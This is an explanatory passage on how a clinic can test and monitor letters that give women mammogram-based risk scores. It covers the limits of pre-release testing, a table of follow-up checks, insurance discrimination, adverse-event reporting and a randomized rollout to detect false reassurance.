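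Online volunteers are cheap and quick to recruit, but some don't read carefully, as the implausible answers in the Lynch syndrome trial suggest. Online panels are also likely to miss many older women who rarely use the internet. A clinic can test early drafts on online volunteers, but the final test should include people from its own waiting room.

A test can also end too soon to detect harm. The FDA rule suggests a single visit with a time limit, which ends before a participant could skip a mammogram, lose sleep or tell her sister. Participants in these tests usually read about an invented person, and nobody treats them differently afterwards. Even a test of a few hundred real patients is too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 300 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, or 100 women a year at a clinic that sends 10,000 letters a year.

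### After the letters go out

The clinic therefore needs to keep checking once real patients receive the letter.

| What to check | When | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions, asked of a random sample of recipients | Two weeks after the letter | Misreadings that volunteers didn't make |
| Worry and sleep | Two weeks and three months | Distress that doesn't fade |
| Attendance at the next mammogram | When it is due | False reassurance |
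| Extra scans and biopsies | One year | Tests that the score did not justify |
| Treatment by family, employers and insurers | One year | Stigma and discrimination |
| Diagnoses among women with each score | Every year | An estimate that is no longer accurate |

The clinic should compare each result by age, language, race and number skills, because a harm confined to one group can disappear in the average. It also needs results from before the letters began, or from women who have not yet received one, to judge whether 80% attendance is good.

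The harm a risk score could do to someone's insurance is easy to overlook. The FDA warns buyers of genetic tests that American law stops health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, but does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A mammogram score isn't a genetic test, so that law probably doesn't protect the two women. They may learn this only when they apply for a policy.

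Official reporting systems will miss most misunderstandings, because people who have misread their results don't know there is anything to report. Manufacturers must report harmful events linked to their devices, as the FDA reminded the maker of a coeliac disease gene test in a 2025 clearance letter reproduced by Innolitics. Patients and doctors can also report problems through MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary system, where they are asked what the person did because of the result.

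Companies may also publish follow-up studies of only those customers who are likely to have benefited. The 23andMe Research Institute's *Study finds that learning of genetic health risks drives preventive action* (2026) describes more than 1,000 customers who learned that they had a raised genetic risk of a serious condition. Of these, 82% had never had a genetic test for it, although 68% had a relevant personal or family history. That is good evidence that the reports reached people whom ordinary care had missed. But the study followed only people who received a warning and had agreed to take part in research. It left out customers whose reports found nothing, who are the most likely to be harmed by false reassurance.

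The clinic should look most closely at women with low scores. If it introduces the letters gradually and chooses at random which women receive one in the first year, it can compare their attendance with that of the women who don't. It would need about 2,900 women in each group to reliably detect a fall in attendance from 80% to 77%, so a small clinic would have to pool its records with other clinics. Before it sends the first letter, the clinic should also decide how large a fall would make it stop.
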